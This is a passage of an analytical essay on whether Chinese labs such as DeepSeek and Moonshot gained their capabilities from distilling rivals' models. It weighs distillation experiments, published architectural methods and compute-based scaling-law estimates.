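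A student model can sometimes gain more from having another model grade its answers than from imitating another model's answers. In the *Soft-SVeRL* experiment, reinforcement learning with grades from GPT-OSS-20B raised the student's AIME score to 39.3%, while imitating the much larger GPT-OSS-120B lowered it. Both methods relied on an OpenAI model, but the graded student never learned to predict OpenAI's text, so tests that look for a teacher's wording might miss this kind of help.

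Another lab's models can also help choose or create practice tasks. Guha and colleagues used small OpenAI models to pick out difficult or promising questions, which raised their students' average scores by 4 to 6 points over choosing questions at random. This was a larger gain than they got from switching the teacher from R1 to QwQ-32B. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude to create tasks for reinforcement learning, so this kind of help may be important. But DeepSeek did a similar job with its own older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, which wrote programs that generated tests for over 7,000 competitive programming problems. DeepSeek then checked the tests against solutions known to be right or wrong.

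Lambert therefore makes a convincing case that a lab can't build a flagship model by distillation alone, but his argument is a weaker reason to expect distillation to contribute little. A few thousand examples or a good grader can make millions of the student model's own attempts more productive, and comparing how much text each source supplied would not measure that effect.

### From small students to flagships

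Most of the students in these experiments had between 3 and 32 billion parameters, and many were far weaker than their teachers, so a flagship model might gain less from distillation. DeepSeek's V3-Base could already solve enough problems to begin reinforcement learning, but the company's smaller models couldn't. Microsoft AI warns that the benefits of new datasets "often diminish as the compute budget increases", which is why it tests each change on models of several sizes.

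A student may also have less to learn as it approaches its teacher. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites research that treats the teacher's ability as an upper limit on the student's. Lambert disagrees. He points out that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of the larger Claude Opus, though he thinks much of Sonnet's quality came from distilling Opus. Any such limit applies only to imitation, since reinforcement learning can take the student further.

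A flagship model might instead gain more from distillation than the small student models did. The larger models distilled from R1 generally learned more from the same examples than the smaller ones. The accused labs also mostly wanted help with long programming and agentic tasks, where early successes are rare, and few of the published experiments cover such tasks.

The tests are also narrow. Guha and colleagues' best student scored 53.3% on the 2025 AIME, up from 8.0% before distillation, but its score on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of expert knowledge, fell from 12.7% to 10.2%. Both Humanity's Last Exam scores are low enough to be mostly guesswork, but the student clearly hadn't gained expert knowledge to match its mathematics. Epoch AI makes a similar point about R1's students, whose apparent compute savings were far larger on MATH than on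 GPQA Diamond.

The size of the gain also depends on what the researchers compare distillation with, as these three experiments show:

| Experiment | Alternative to imitating the teacher | Advantage of imitation |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1*, 32-billion-parameter student | Reinforcement learning without a teacher | 25.6 points on AIME 2024 |
| *The Distillation Game* | The same questions, with answers but no reasoning | 1 to 5 points on MATH |
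| *Soft-SVeRL* | Reinforcement learning with another model as the grader | −7.5 points on AIME 2024 |

Without Claude, Moonshot could have trained Kimi on reasoning from an open model such as R1, or from an earlier Kimi, before starting reinforcement learning. None of the alternatives above quite matches this. For Moonshot's case, the most useful experiment would be to train several copies of one large base model, each on examples from a different source (Claude, an open model or an earlier Kimi), then give them all the same reinforcement learning and measure how much of Claude's advantage remained.

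## Original methods, copied methods and parallel discovery

DeepSeek and Moonshot have published new methods for building and training models, and researchers who defended Moonshot in July pointed to those used in Kimi K3. A rival model's answers are little help in inventing such methods. A lab could train on a million of Claude's answers without learning how Claude stores earlier text in memory or which reinforcement learning algorithm Anthropic uses.

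A lab can also ask a rival's model for engineering help, as Anthropic says Alibaba's staff did when designing new models. But DeepSeek published three of its best-known methods between January and May 2024, when models were far weaker at research. Those methods must have come mainly from its own researchers and the public work they built on.

### Multi-head latent attention

When a language model writes a new token, a mechanism called attention compares it with every earlier token. The model computes a query for the new token, matches it against a key for each earlier one, and uses the matches to weight a set of values. It stores all the keys and values in memory, in what is called the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them. The cache grows with every token, and in long conversations it can take up more memory than the chips have free.

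DeepSeek's answer, multi-head latent attention (MLA), appeared in its V2 model in May 2024. It stores one short summary of each token and rebuilds the keys and values from that. Leaving out some details in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the calculation for a token with internal representation $h_t$ is

$$c_t=W^{D}h_t,\qquad k_t=W^{K}c_t,\qquad v_t=W^{V}c_t$$

Training sets the three matrices $W$. The model stores only the summary $c_t$ and a short extra key that records the token's position.

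Moonshot uses MLA in some of K3's layers. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, by the newsletter writer codepointer, reports that each of these layers stores 1,152 bytes per token, compared with 49,152 for ordinary attention of the same size. That is a 42-fold saving, but older methods already used less memory than ordinary attention by making its parallel "heads" share keys and values. If K3's 96 heads shared eight sets, each layer would store 4,096 bytes per token, about 3.6 times as much as with MLA. However, *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) reports that the older methods perform worse than ordinary attention, while MLA performs better.

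### Fine-grained experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. This lets the model store a lot of knowledge without using all of it at every step. Google researchers had built a large model of this kind, GShard, by 2020.

*DeepSeekMoE* (2024) proposed splitting the experts into smaller ones and using more of them for each token. A router that picks 2 of 16 experts has 120 possible combinations. Splitting each expert into four lets the router pick 8 of 64 for the same computation, which gives about 4.4 billion. DeepSeek also added shared experts that process every token, so that the others don't each have to learn the same common patterns. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion, or 5.5%, for each token.

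Routers tend to send too much work to a few experts and too little to the rest. The usual remedy is to penalise imbalance during training, but too strong a penalty makes the model worse. For V3, DeepSeek instead adds a small bias to each expert's score when the router chooses experts. After every training step, it lowers the bias for overloaded experts and raises it for underloaded ones.

### Sparse attention

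MLA shrinks what the model stores, but the model still compares each new token with every earlier one. DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which came out in September 2025, cuts the number of comparisons. A small, cheap component called the indexer scores every earlier token $s$ for its relevance to the current token $t$:

$$I_{t,s}=\sum_j w_{t,j}\,\text{ReLU}(q_{t,j}\cdot k_s)$$

Here $q_{t,j}$ and $k_s$ are small queries and keys made for the indexer, $w_{t,j}$ are weights, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The main attention then uses only the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens. At the end of a 131,072-token text, that is one token in 64.

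The total saving is smaller because the indexer still has to score everything. Adding the method also took a lot of training. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek first trained the indexer to imitate the model's own attention, which is a form of distillation that doesn't use a rival's model. It then trained the whole model on 944 billion tokens, about 6% of the number used to pretrain V3.

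DeepSeek's evidence for sparse attention is unusually clean, because its experimental model V3.2-Exp had the same post-training as its predecessor and no other change to the architecture. The two models scored similarly on benchmarks and in user votes, and V3.2-Exp scored 4 points higher on an independent test of reasoning over long documents. The comparison shows that sparse attention saves money at about the same quality, but not that it makes a model more capable.

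### GRPO

Developers had often used an algorithm called PPO for reinforcement learning. PPO needs a second model, usually about as large as the one being trained, to predict how much reward an answer will earn. Training then makes the first model more likely to give answers that beat the prediction. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) replaced the second model's prediction with the average reward of the first model's own answers to the same question. DeepSeek later used this algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), to train R1-Zero.

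Shao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 questions, with 64 answers to each. Its score rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. It also improved from 84.6% to 88.8% on a Chinese mathematics test that this stage of training hadn't covered.

GRPO belongs to a family of methods that goes back to REINFORCE, an algorithm published in 1992. The original GRPO, which other researchers soon improved on, divides each advantage by the spread of the group's rewards. This gives extra weight to questions the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. A critique from March 2025 led to a variant called Dr. GRPO, which drops the division. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares it with GRPO and DAPO. The formula DeepSeek gives for V3.2 also drops the division.

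### Moonshot's methods

Moonshot's best-known method, Kimi Delta Attention, replaces the growing cache in most of K3's layers with a table of fixed size. Each attention head keeps a 128-by-128 matrix $S$ and updates it at every token:

$$S_t=(I-\beta_t k_t k_t^\top)\,\text{Diag}(\alpha_t)\,S_{t-1}+\beta_t k_t v_t^\top$$

The first term, read from right to left, fades the old contents at the rates in $\alpha_t$ and then erases whatever the table held for the new key. The last term writes the new value. To read the table, the model multiplies it by the current query.

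Several earlier designs used fixed-size tables. One, Gated DeltaNet, fades the whole table at a single rate, and Moonshot gave each of the table's 128 rows its own rate. In Moonshot's tests on three artificial memory tasks, the version with separate rates matched or beat Gated DeltaNet at every length. On two of the tasks, it reached full accuracy in about a third of the training steps.

A fixed-size table can't reliably return an exact detail from far back in the text, so K3 uses these tables in 69 layers and MLA in 24. By codepointer's calculation, K3's memory use grows by 27 KiB per token, compared with 105 KiB if every layer used MLA. But the tables take up the same space however short the text is, so K3 needs more memory than an all-MLA model for texts shorter than about 2,900 tokens.

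Moonshot has published other advances too:

- **Attention residuals** let each layer choose which earlier layers to draw on. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, describes a small but consistent improvement that adds about 4% to the cost of training.
- **Quantile balancing** calculates the bias for each of K3's 896 experts directly. DeepSeek's method adjusts it in fixed steps, which can be too slow or overshoot with so many experts.
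- **Agent Swarm** trains a model to divide a task among agents that work in parallel. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that it made broad web searches up to 4.5 times faster and raised a measure of their accuracy from 72.8% to 79.0%.

Together, K3's changes let it match its predecessor K2's error in predicting unseen text with 2.5 times fewer FLOP, a compute multiplier of 2.5. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) credits improved training and data "recipes" as well as architecture for this gain, and better data could include text from a rival's model. The comparison is only with K2, so it doesn't show whether K3 is more efficient than Claude or GPT.

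### Replication and adoption

DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their models' weights, so outsiders can confirm that the models use these methods and can try to improve them. *IndexCache* (2026) notes that the computation DeepSeek's indexer requires becomes significant in long texts, and lets layers reuse one another's selections. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) tests this reuse on DeepSeek-V3.2. When one layer in eight made its own selection, scores showed no statistically clear loss on any of three long-text benchmarks. When only one in 32 did, the score on the worst-affected benchmark fell by about 30 points.

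Other labs have put the methods into their own models:

| Method | Published by | Earlier public work | Later users include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained experts | DeepSeek, January 2024 | GShard | Alibaba, Moonshot |
| GRPO | DeepSeek, February 2024 | REINFORCE, PPO | Meta |
| Multi-head latent attention | DeepSeek, May 2024 | Shared keys and values | Moonshot, Zhipu |
| DeepSeek Sparse Attention | DeepSeek, September 2025 | Other sparse attention | Moonshot, Zhipu |
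| Kimi Delta Attention | Moonshot, October 2025 | Gated DeltaNet | Zhipu |

The most common design for large mixture-of-experts models now includes fine-grained experts, according to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026). In one quarter of 2026, 23% of the new models listed in the model catalogue hfviewer used MLA. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) attributes GRPO's quick spread to its efficiency and R1's success with it. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), Meta used GRPO in SWE-RL to train a model to fix software, and the model solved 41.0% of the problems in a human-checked version of SWE-bench.

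A competitor's adoption of a method is better evidence that it works than the original lab's own tests, because the competitor is risking an expensive training run. In November, Moonshot replaced all 24 of K3's MLA layers with DeepSeek's sparse attention in its next model, K3.1 Pro, which strongly suggests that the method works outside DeepSeek's own tests.

Adoption is weaker evidence that a method was new. American frontier labs publish little about their architectures, so one of them may have been using something like MLA before DeepSeek described it. DeepSeek's researchers would still deserve credit for working it out, unless someone had told them about the method.

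The table also shows that K3 combines DeepSeek's compressed memory and shared experts with Moonshot's own table-based attention, so some of its closeness to the frontier comes from another follower's research. Published methods help the big American labs too. Epoch AI points out that these labs read the same literature and can apply a good idea with ten times the computing power. A published method may therefore advance the whole field without shortening a follower's lag.

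### Invention, reconstruction and parallel discovery

Without using a rival's model outputs, a lab can invent a method, reconstruct it from public hints about a rival's work, or discover it independently at about the same time as someone else.

MLA is a good candidate for an original method. Others had already tried to shrink the cache, but there was no well-known model to copy this solution from.

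Fine-grained experts look more like parallel discovery. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) cites a February 2024 study of them by Krajewski and colleagues, which came out a month after *DeepSeekMoE*. A month is little time to read a paper, run a large set of experiments and write them up, so the two groups were probably working on the idea separately.

Epoch AI gives an example of reconstruction from biology. After Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team built a similar system called RoseTTAFold within seven months. The team knew the broad design but not the exact architecture or training methods. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on one measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, and used perhaps half the computation.

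Many cases are hard to classify. Raschka notes that K3 compresses the input to its experts in essentially the same way as Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model from the American company Nvidia. Korea's Solar Open 2 has three table-based layers for every ordinary attention layer, much like K3, and needs about a quarter of the memory and computation of a model with only ordinary attention, according to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026). Either similarity could come from copying or from two teams independently finding the same solution.

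A lab that invents its own methods could in principle overtake the leader, while one that only reconstructs methods needs a leader to follow. But inventing a method, copying one and discovering one in parallel are all distinct from distillation. If a lab would have found a method anyway, the method's benefit belongs in $Y_{\text{without}}$, the capability the lab would have had without a rival's outputs.

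### The race after o1

OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024. OpenAI said that reinforcement learning had taught the model to reason at length before answering, and that more training and more thinking time both improved the results. It kept the reasoning hidden. By December, DeepSeek had an internal version of R1 good enough to help train V3. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 and Moonshot released its own reasoning model, Kimi k1.5.

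DeepSeek published GRPO seven months before OpenAI announced o1, so it didn't get the algorithm from that announcement. But DeepSeekMath, the paper that introduced GRPO, limited answers to 1,024 tokens, and its model gained only 5 points on the MATH benchmark. Between that paper and R1, DeepSeek moved to much longer reasoning and far more reinforcement learning, the direction OpenAI had described publicly.

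R1 is therefore probably best described as a reconstruction that used DeepSeek's own algorithm. DeepSeek may already have been working in that direction before September, which would make R1 closer to parallel discovery, but its published work doesn't show whether it was. Two Chinese labs released reasoning models in the same month, but both had seen o1 and were more likely responding to it than making the same discovery independently.

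Knowing that something works can save a lab a lot of time. Epoch AI calls this the "four-minute mile" effect, after the running barrier that others broke soon after the first person did. For example, a lab might have five promising ideas for improving reasoning, only one of which works, and need two months to test each. If it tries them in random order, it will take six months on average to find the right one. If it learns from a rival's announcement which one works, it will take two months.

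The lab gains those four months from the leader, but it would gain them even without access to the leader's model. An analyst who assumed that followers either invent or distil would wrongly credit the gain to distillation. Frontier labs benefit in the same way. Epoch AI has heard second-hand that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement.

### Efficient architecture and post-training data

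Citing K3's architecture in Moonshot's defence doesn't address the accusation, which is about training data. Kimi Delta Attention works the same way whether the text it processes came from Moonshot's staff, an earlier Kimi or Claude. A lab that excels at designing attention could still buy Claude's answers from a reseller to use as training examples. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that Moonshot did not disclose K3's training datasets when it launched the model.

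Defenders can reply that efficiency improves capability indirectly, because a lab can use the computation it saves on pretraining for post-training. Suppose a lab spends 90% of its budget on pretraining and 10% on post-training. With K3's 2.5-fold saving, it could pretrain an equally good base model for 36% of the budget and have 64% left for post-training, more than six times as much as before.

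DeepSeek has shifted its spending toward post-training. It reported that post-training took 5,000 of the 2.788 million GPU-hours in V3's final training, or about 0.2%. For V3.2, post-training cost more than 10% as much as pretraining. The two figures may not count the same things, and the earlier one leaves out previous research and experiments, but accounting differences alone can't explain so large a change. According to codepointer, Moonshot's savings also helped pay for K3's reinforcement learning. Moonshot created over 51 million sandboxes, isolated virtual computers where a model can practise using software, during training and evaluation.

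Brendan Burke, a semiconductor analyst quoted by Osmonbekov, argues that scarcity pushed Chinese labs to find efficient methods "instead of just throwing more compute at an inefficient technique". That is plausible, but efficiency alone hadn't closed the gap between open and closed models by late 2025. DeepSeek wrote in its V3.2 paper that the gap seemed to be widening, and listed too little computation in post-training and weak performance as agents among the causes.

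The reply shows that a lab's own research matters, but not how much distillation contributes. A lab could spend the computation it saves on reinforcement learning that starts from Claude's examples, which would make a rival's outputs more valuable to it. But if long attempts take less computation, the lab could also produce its own examples and have less use for a rival's. DeepSeek and Moonshot both produce some of their own examples. For V3.2, DeepSeek trained specialist models in areas such as mathematics and programming, then used their answers to train the final model. Moonshot trained nine versions of K3 with reinforcement learning and combined them into one.

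Moonshot's way of combining them wouldn't work with Claude. The student writes its own answer, and each token $y_t$ earns a reward based on how much more likely the teacher would have been to write it:

$$r_t=\text{clip}\left(\log\frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(y_t)}{p_{\text{student}}(y_t)}\right)$$

Clipping keeps extreme values from dominating. Moonshot can calculate the probability that its own models assign to text another model wrote, but Anthropic doesn't give customers that probability for Claude. If Claude's answers went into K3, they most likely did so earlier, in the worked examples that Moonshot used before reinforcement learning.

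### Choosing data as research

Even a lab that trains on a rival's answers has to decide what to ask, which answers to keep and how to mix them with its other data. These decisions take skill, and DeepSeek was working on similar problems well before the current accusations. To find mathematics on the web, Shao and colleagues trained a classifier on 500,000 mathematical pages and 500,000 ordinary ones, then used it to search 40 billion pages. People checked the sites where it found the most mathematics and marked relevant pages it had missed, which the researchers used to retrain it. After four rounds they had 35.5 million pages, or 120 billion tokens.

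They then trained copies of a small model on different collections, for 150 billion tokens each. The copy trained on DeepSeek's pages scored 13.6% on MATH, compared with 11.2% for the best of the three public alternatives and 3.0% without any mathematical training. Part of the advantage came from the larger size of DeepSeek's collection, because the smaller ones had to be repeated during training. But DeepSeek's pages were already ahead at 50 billion tokens, before the best alternative had started to repeat. The researchers also found that scientific papers, which many labs routinely included, brought no clear benefit.

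Guha and colleagues varied the source of the questions and found that the same kind of work affects how much a lab gains from a teacher model. DeepSeek also had to balance accuracy against length when it used an early version of R1 to train V3, because R1's long reasoning would have made V3's answers long too.

A lab that selects well from Claude's answers deserves credit for the selection, but it may still have needed Claude. Comparing Claude with other teacher models could separate the effect of the selection from the effect of the teacher, but only if the researchers selected each teacher's answers with equal care.

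## Compute estimates and scaling laws

The amount of computation used to train a model roughly predicts its capability. Analysts can use this to look for signs of distillation without needing access records or the lab's cooperation. They estimate how much computation a follower used to train a model, then compare the model's capability with that of a typical model trained with the same amount at the time. Distillation is one possible explanation for any excess capability, or residual. Economists measure technological progress in a similar way, by subtracting the effects of extra labour and capital from economic growth.

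### Counting the operations

A standard rule gives the total computation for pretraining:

$$C=6ND$$

Here $C$ is the number of FLOP, $N$ is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and $D$ is the number of training tokens. Each token requires one multiplication and one addition per active parameter to make the prediction, and about four more operations to calculate how to adjust that parameter. The rule leaves out reinforcement learning and attention's comparisons between tokens.

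DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so

$$C=6\times(37\times10^{9})\times(14.8\times10^{12})\approx3.3\times10^{24}$$

This estimate fits the 2.664 million hours of chip time that the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives for pretraining. Each of DeepSeek's H800s, chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, would have averaged $3.4\times10^{14}$ FLOP per second, or 23% of the chip's peak speed at the low precision DeepSeek used. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15% to 35% for pretraining on H800s. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates $2.9\times10^{24}$ FLOP using different formulas.

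Anyone can count DeepSeek-V3's parameters because its weights are public, but the token count is the company's own figure. If DeepSeek had understated both the tokens and the GPU hours, these checks would not detect it.

The table applies the rule to other models, using figures from *Kimi K2* (2025), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and Moonshot AI's description of K3. The two token counts for K3 are assumptions. The lower is K2's count and the higher is V4-Pro's.

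| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | $3.3\times10^{24}$ |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | $3.0\times10^{24}$ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | $2.5\times10^{24}$ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | $9.7\times10^{24}$ |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 15.5–33 trillion (assumed) | $0.97$–$2.1\times10^{25}$ |

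American frontier labs rarely publish either number, so estimates for the leader are usually less certain. For o1, Epoch AI gives a "speculative guesstimate" of $4\times10^{25}$ FLOP, ten times its estimate for R1. Epoch assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for further training.

### From computation to capability

The next step is to predict capability from computation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on one scale using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then related each model's capability $Y$ to its training computation:

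$$Y=k\ln C+b$$

The slope $k$ is how much capability rises with computation, and $b$ reflects the quality of the lab's algorithms and data. The estimate of $k$ comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in scale. The average slope was 0.168, so multiplying computation by ten adds about 0.39 points, or 70% of the difference between GPT-4.5 (2.09) and GPT-5 (2.65).

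Among frontier models, $b$ rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of about 6 each year ($e^{0.297/0.168}$).

Suppose a follower matches a leader's model after a lag of $t$ years, and the field's methods improve by a factor of $g$ a year. The residual is then

$$R=\frac{C_{\text{leader}}/C_{\text{follower}}}{g^{\,t}}$$

A residual of 1 means the follower did as well as its compute and the field's general progress would predict. A residual of 3 means it did as well as a typical lab with three times its compute.

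### How fast the field improves

The residual depends heavily on $g$, and estimates of $g$ vary widely. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every 8 months, a roughly threefold improvement each year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimated a threefold yearly improvement, but it used the falling prices of open models, which reflect the cost of running models rather than training them.

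More recent estimates are higher. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate lies between twofold and fiftyfold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model's capabilities falls. Its estimates for 2023 to 2025 ranged from 16-fold to 60-fold a year, and its forecast for the following year was about 20-fold.

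The last column shows how much of a tenfold compute gap would remain unexplained after 7 months, which is Epoch AI's figure for the average lag of Chinese models.

| Estimate | Improvement per year | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 3× | 5.3 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 3.5 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 10× | 2.6 |
| MIRI, expected rate | 20× | 1.7 |
| MIRI, highest estimate | 60× | 0.9 |

MIRI's kind of estimate seems the most suitable for a follower, which is trying to reach a level that others have already reached. But distillation also reduces the compute needed to catch up. If the estimate is based partly on models distilled from stronger ones, subtracting its rate from the gap also removes some of the effect of distillation that the analyst is trying to measure. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their calculation for a related reason, but researchers can exclude only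 the ones they know about.

DistilBERT, a small language model distilled from Google's BERT, shows how large this distortion can be. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the training computation. The apparent thirtyfold gain in efficiency comes from leaving out the computation used to train BERT.

The choice of models to compare can also produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the computation. A fivefold improvement every month would compound to $5^{12}$, or about 244 million times, over a year. More likely, Grok 4 was inefficient for its size, in which case any follower compared with it would also have a large residual.

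A single rate of algorithmic progress may not suit both large and small labs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on small models trained with and without various innovations. Most innovations gave modest gains that didn't depend on scale. But the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, had a larger advantage over the older LSTM as compute increased. Epoch AI puts that advantage at 6.3-fold at $10^{15}$ FLOP and 26-fold at $3\times10^{16}$ FLOP.

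If a new method's advantage grew that steeply, a lab with a tenth of the computation would gain about 2.6 times less from it. A field-wide rate would then overstate how much general progress had helped the follower, so the true residual would be larger. This is speculative, because leaders and followers already use Transformers, and V3's training run was over a million times larger than the largest of these experiments.

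### What a tenfold gap leaves

If a follower matches a model trained with ten times its compute, and methods improve threefold over the lag, a factor of $10/3$, or about 3.3, remains unexplained. On Ho and colleagues' scale, that factor corresponds to 0.2 points, roughly a third of the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

Suppose the compute gap could be three times smaller or larger, so it lies between 3.3 and 30, and progress over the lag was between twofold and sixfold. The residual then ranges from $3.3/6$, or about 0.6, to $30/2=15$.

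Those extremes occur only if both inputs are at the ends of their ranges. If the errors are independent and each range covers 90% of the possibilities, the combined 90% range is narrower, about 0.8 to 10, but still includes 1.

The range includes 1, which would mean no unexplained advantage, but it also includes an advantage worth ten times the follower's computation. The calculation is therefore consistent both with distillation contributing nothing and with it accounting for most of the follower's progress.

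Even a precisely estimated residual of 1 wouldn't show that distillation had no effect. A lab with below-average engineers or data might have had a residual of 0.5 without training on a rival's outputs, and distillation could have raised it to 1.

R1 and o1 are a real example of a tenfold gap in computation, if Epoch AI's guess about o1 is right. R1 came out about four months after OpenAI announced o1. If methods improve tenfold a year, the residual is 4.6. Epoch AI's range of twofold to fiftyfold a year puts it between 2.7 and 7.9, which seems to rule out 1, the value at which better methods would explain the whole gap. But if o1 used a third as much computation as Epoch AI guesses, the range becomes 0.9 to 2.6. R1 also matched o1 on only some benchmarks.

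People often compare labs' current resources, but the formula requires the computation behind the older model that the follower has matched. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that notable models' compute budgets grow 4.1-fold a year, or about 2.3-fold in 7 months. A follower with a tenth of the leader's current computation has between a fifth and a quarter of what the leader used 7 months earlier. With threefold progress, using the leader's earlier computation lowers the residual from 3.3 to 1.5.

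### Better data and better architecture

Suppose that better measurements did establish a residual of 3.3. It would still combine everything the follower did better than a typical lab.

Data alone could account for a factor of that size. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a base model that performs about as well as V4-Pro's but uses 8 or 16 billion active parameters instead of 49 billion. If DeepSeek trained both on the same number of tokens, the newer model took between a sixth and a third of the computation. DeepSeek attributes part of the improvement to better selection of training data. Distillation could have contributed if the selected data included more text from rival models, but more careful filtering of web text could also explain the gain.

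The effect of architecture is also hard to isolate. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours to train, 11 times as many as V3, for comparable or worse performance. It attributes the difference to V3's architecture and low-precision arithmetic. But low precision makes each chip faster without reducing the number of operations, and Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate of only a twofold gain from mixture-of-experts designs. Much of the difference may therefore have come from data or from Meta's inefficiency.

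An analyst can't just multiply the gains from each method to see whether they explain the gap. In one of Gundlach and colleagues' comparisons, the product of the individual efficiency gains was 21.7, but a model with all the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient.

K3's architecture is also weaker evidence against distillation than it first appears. Moonshot reports that K3 is 2.5 times as efficient as K2, which came out a year earlier, but even the lower estimates of efficiency gains across the field are about threefold a year. On those figures, the changes Moonshot describes would roughly keep it level with other labs and explain little of any advantage over them. The comparison is approximate because Moonshot measures efficiency differently from the researchers who made those estimates.

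### Undisclosed chips

A follower would also appear unusually efficient if it had more computing power than outsiders knew about. Epoch AI estimates, in a report summarised on its *Geopolitics of AI* page, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.) The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing power. Trade records also suggest smuggling through Malaysia. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

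If smuggled chips make up a third of the total, an estimate that leaves them out is too low by a factor of 1.5. Correcting for this would reduce a residual of 3.3 to 2.2. A lab with more than a third of its chips smuggled would need a larger correction, but these national figures don't show which labs have the smuggled chips.

Outsiders know little about individual followers' chips. DeepSeek says it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, but that figure covers one cluster, not everything the company had. Tom's Hardware's *China's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5* reports that Moonshot's disclosures point to export-grade Nvidia chips and an unnamed alternative supplier. Epoch AI's first computing estimates for individual developers, published in fall 2026, covered only the largest American ones (*Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026).

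Compute estimates are clearer for American labs than for Chinese ones. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* says that Anthropic probably had over a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much computing power as the whole Chinese AI industry.

Hidden chips would have a limited effect on the estimate for an open model's final training run. The number of active parameters is public, so a lab could hide extra pretraining computation only by understating the number of tokens. To explain a residual of 3.3 this way, DeepSeek would have had to train V3 on about 49 trillion tokens instead of the 14.8 trillion it reported. At its reported training speed, that would have taken its cluster six months instead of less than two.

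A lab could more easily hide the chips it uses for experiments, reinforcement learning and generating its own training examples. $6ND$ doesn't include any of this work, though all of it can improve the final model. If DeepSeek had used smuggled chips to generate millions of worked solutions with its own models, the residual would be much the same as if it had bought those solutions from OpenAI.

### Epoch AI's estimate

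Epoch AI's April 2026 essay starts from known cases of distillation, rather than from a residual, and examines how much computation they saved. Epoch AI thinks distillation, unlike published methods, mainly favours the follower, which has a stronger model to learn from.

Its evidence comes from three sources:

- **Olmo 3.** This open model outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. By the $6ND$ rule, that is also a sixth of the computation. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper bound on distillation's share.
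- **OpenAI's mini models.** Judging by their speed, they may have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. They perform only slightly worse on various benchmarks, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.
- **R1's Qwen students.** They needed several times less pretraining computation for their scores on GPQA Diamond, and orders of magnitude less for their scores on MATH.

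Epoch AI concludes that distillation could reduce the compute a follower needs by several times across a broad range of skills, though it guesses that the saving is probably less than tenfold. If distillation made a follower's compute four times as effective, for example, a lab with 10% of a rival's compute would perform like one with 40%.

The comparison with mini models is the weakest of these. OpenAI can train them on its larger models' full probabilities and hidden reasoning, which its customers can't get. Voters also partly reward style, the trait that early imitators of ChatGPT copied best. Epoch AI notes that the mini models often do worse on tests of factual recall.

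The smaller models distilled from DeepSeek's R1 are more relevant to how follower labs distill from rivals than Epoch AI suggests. DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary training on text that R1 helped produce, whereas Epoch AI says in a footnote to its essay that the models learned from R1's full output probabilities. A lab that was only a customer of a rival could train on text in the same way, if the rival's model showed its reasoning.

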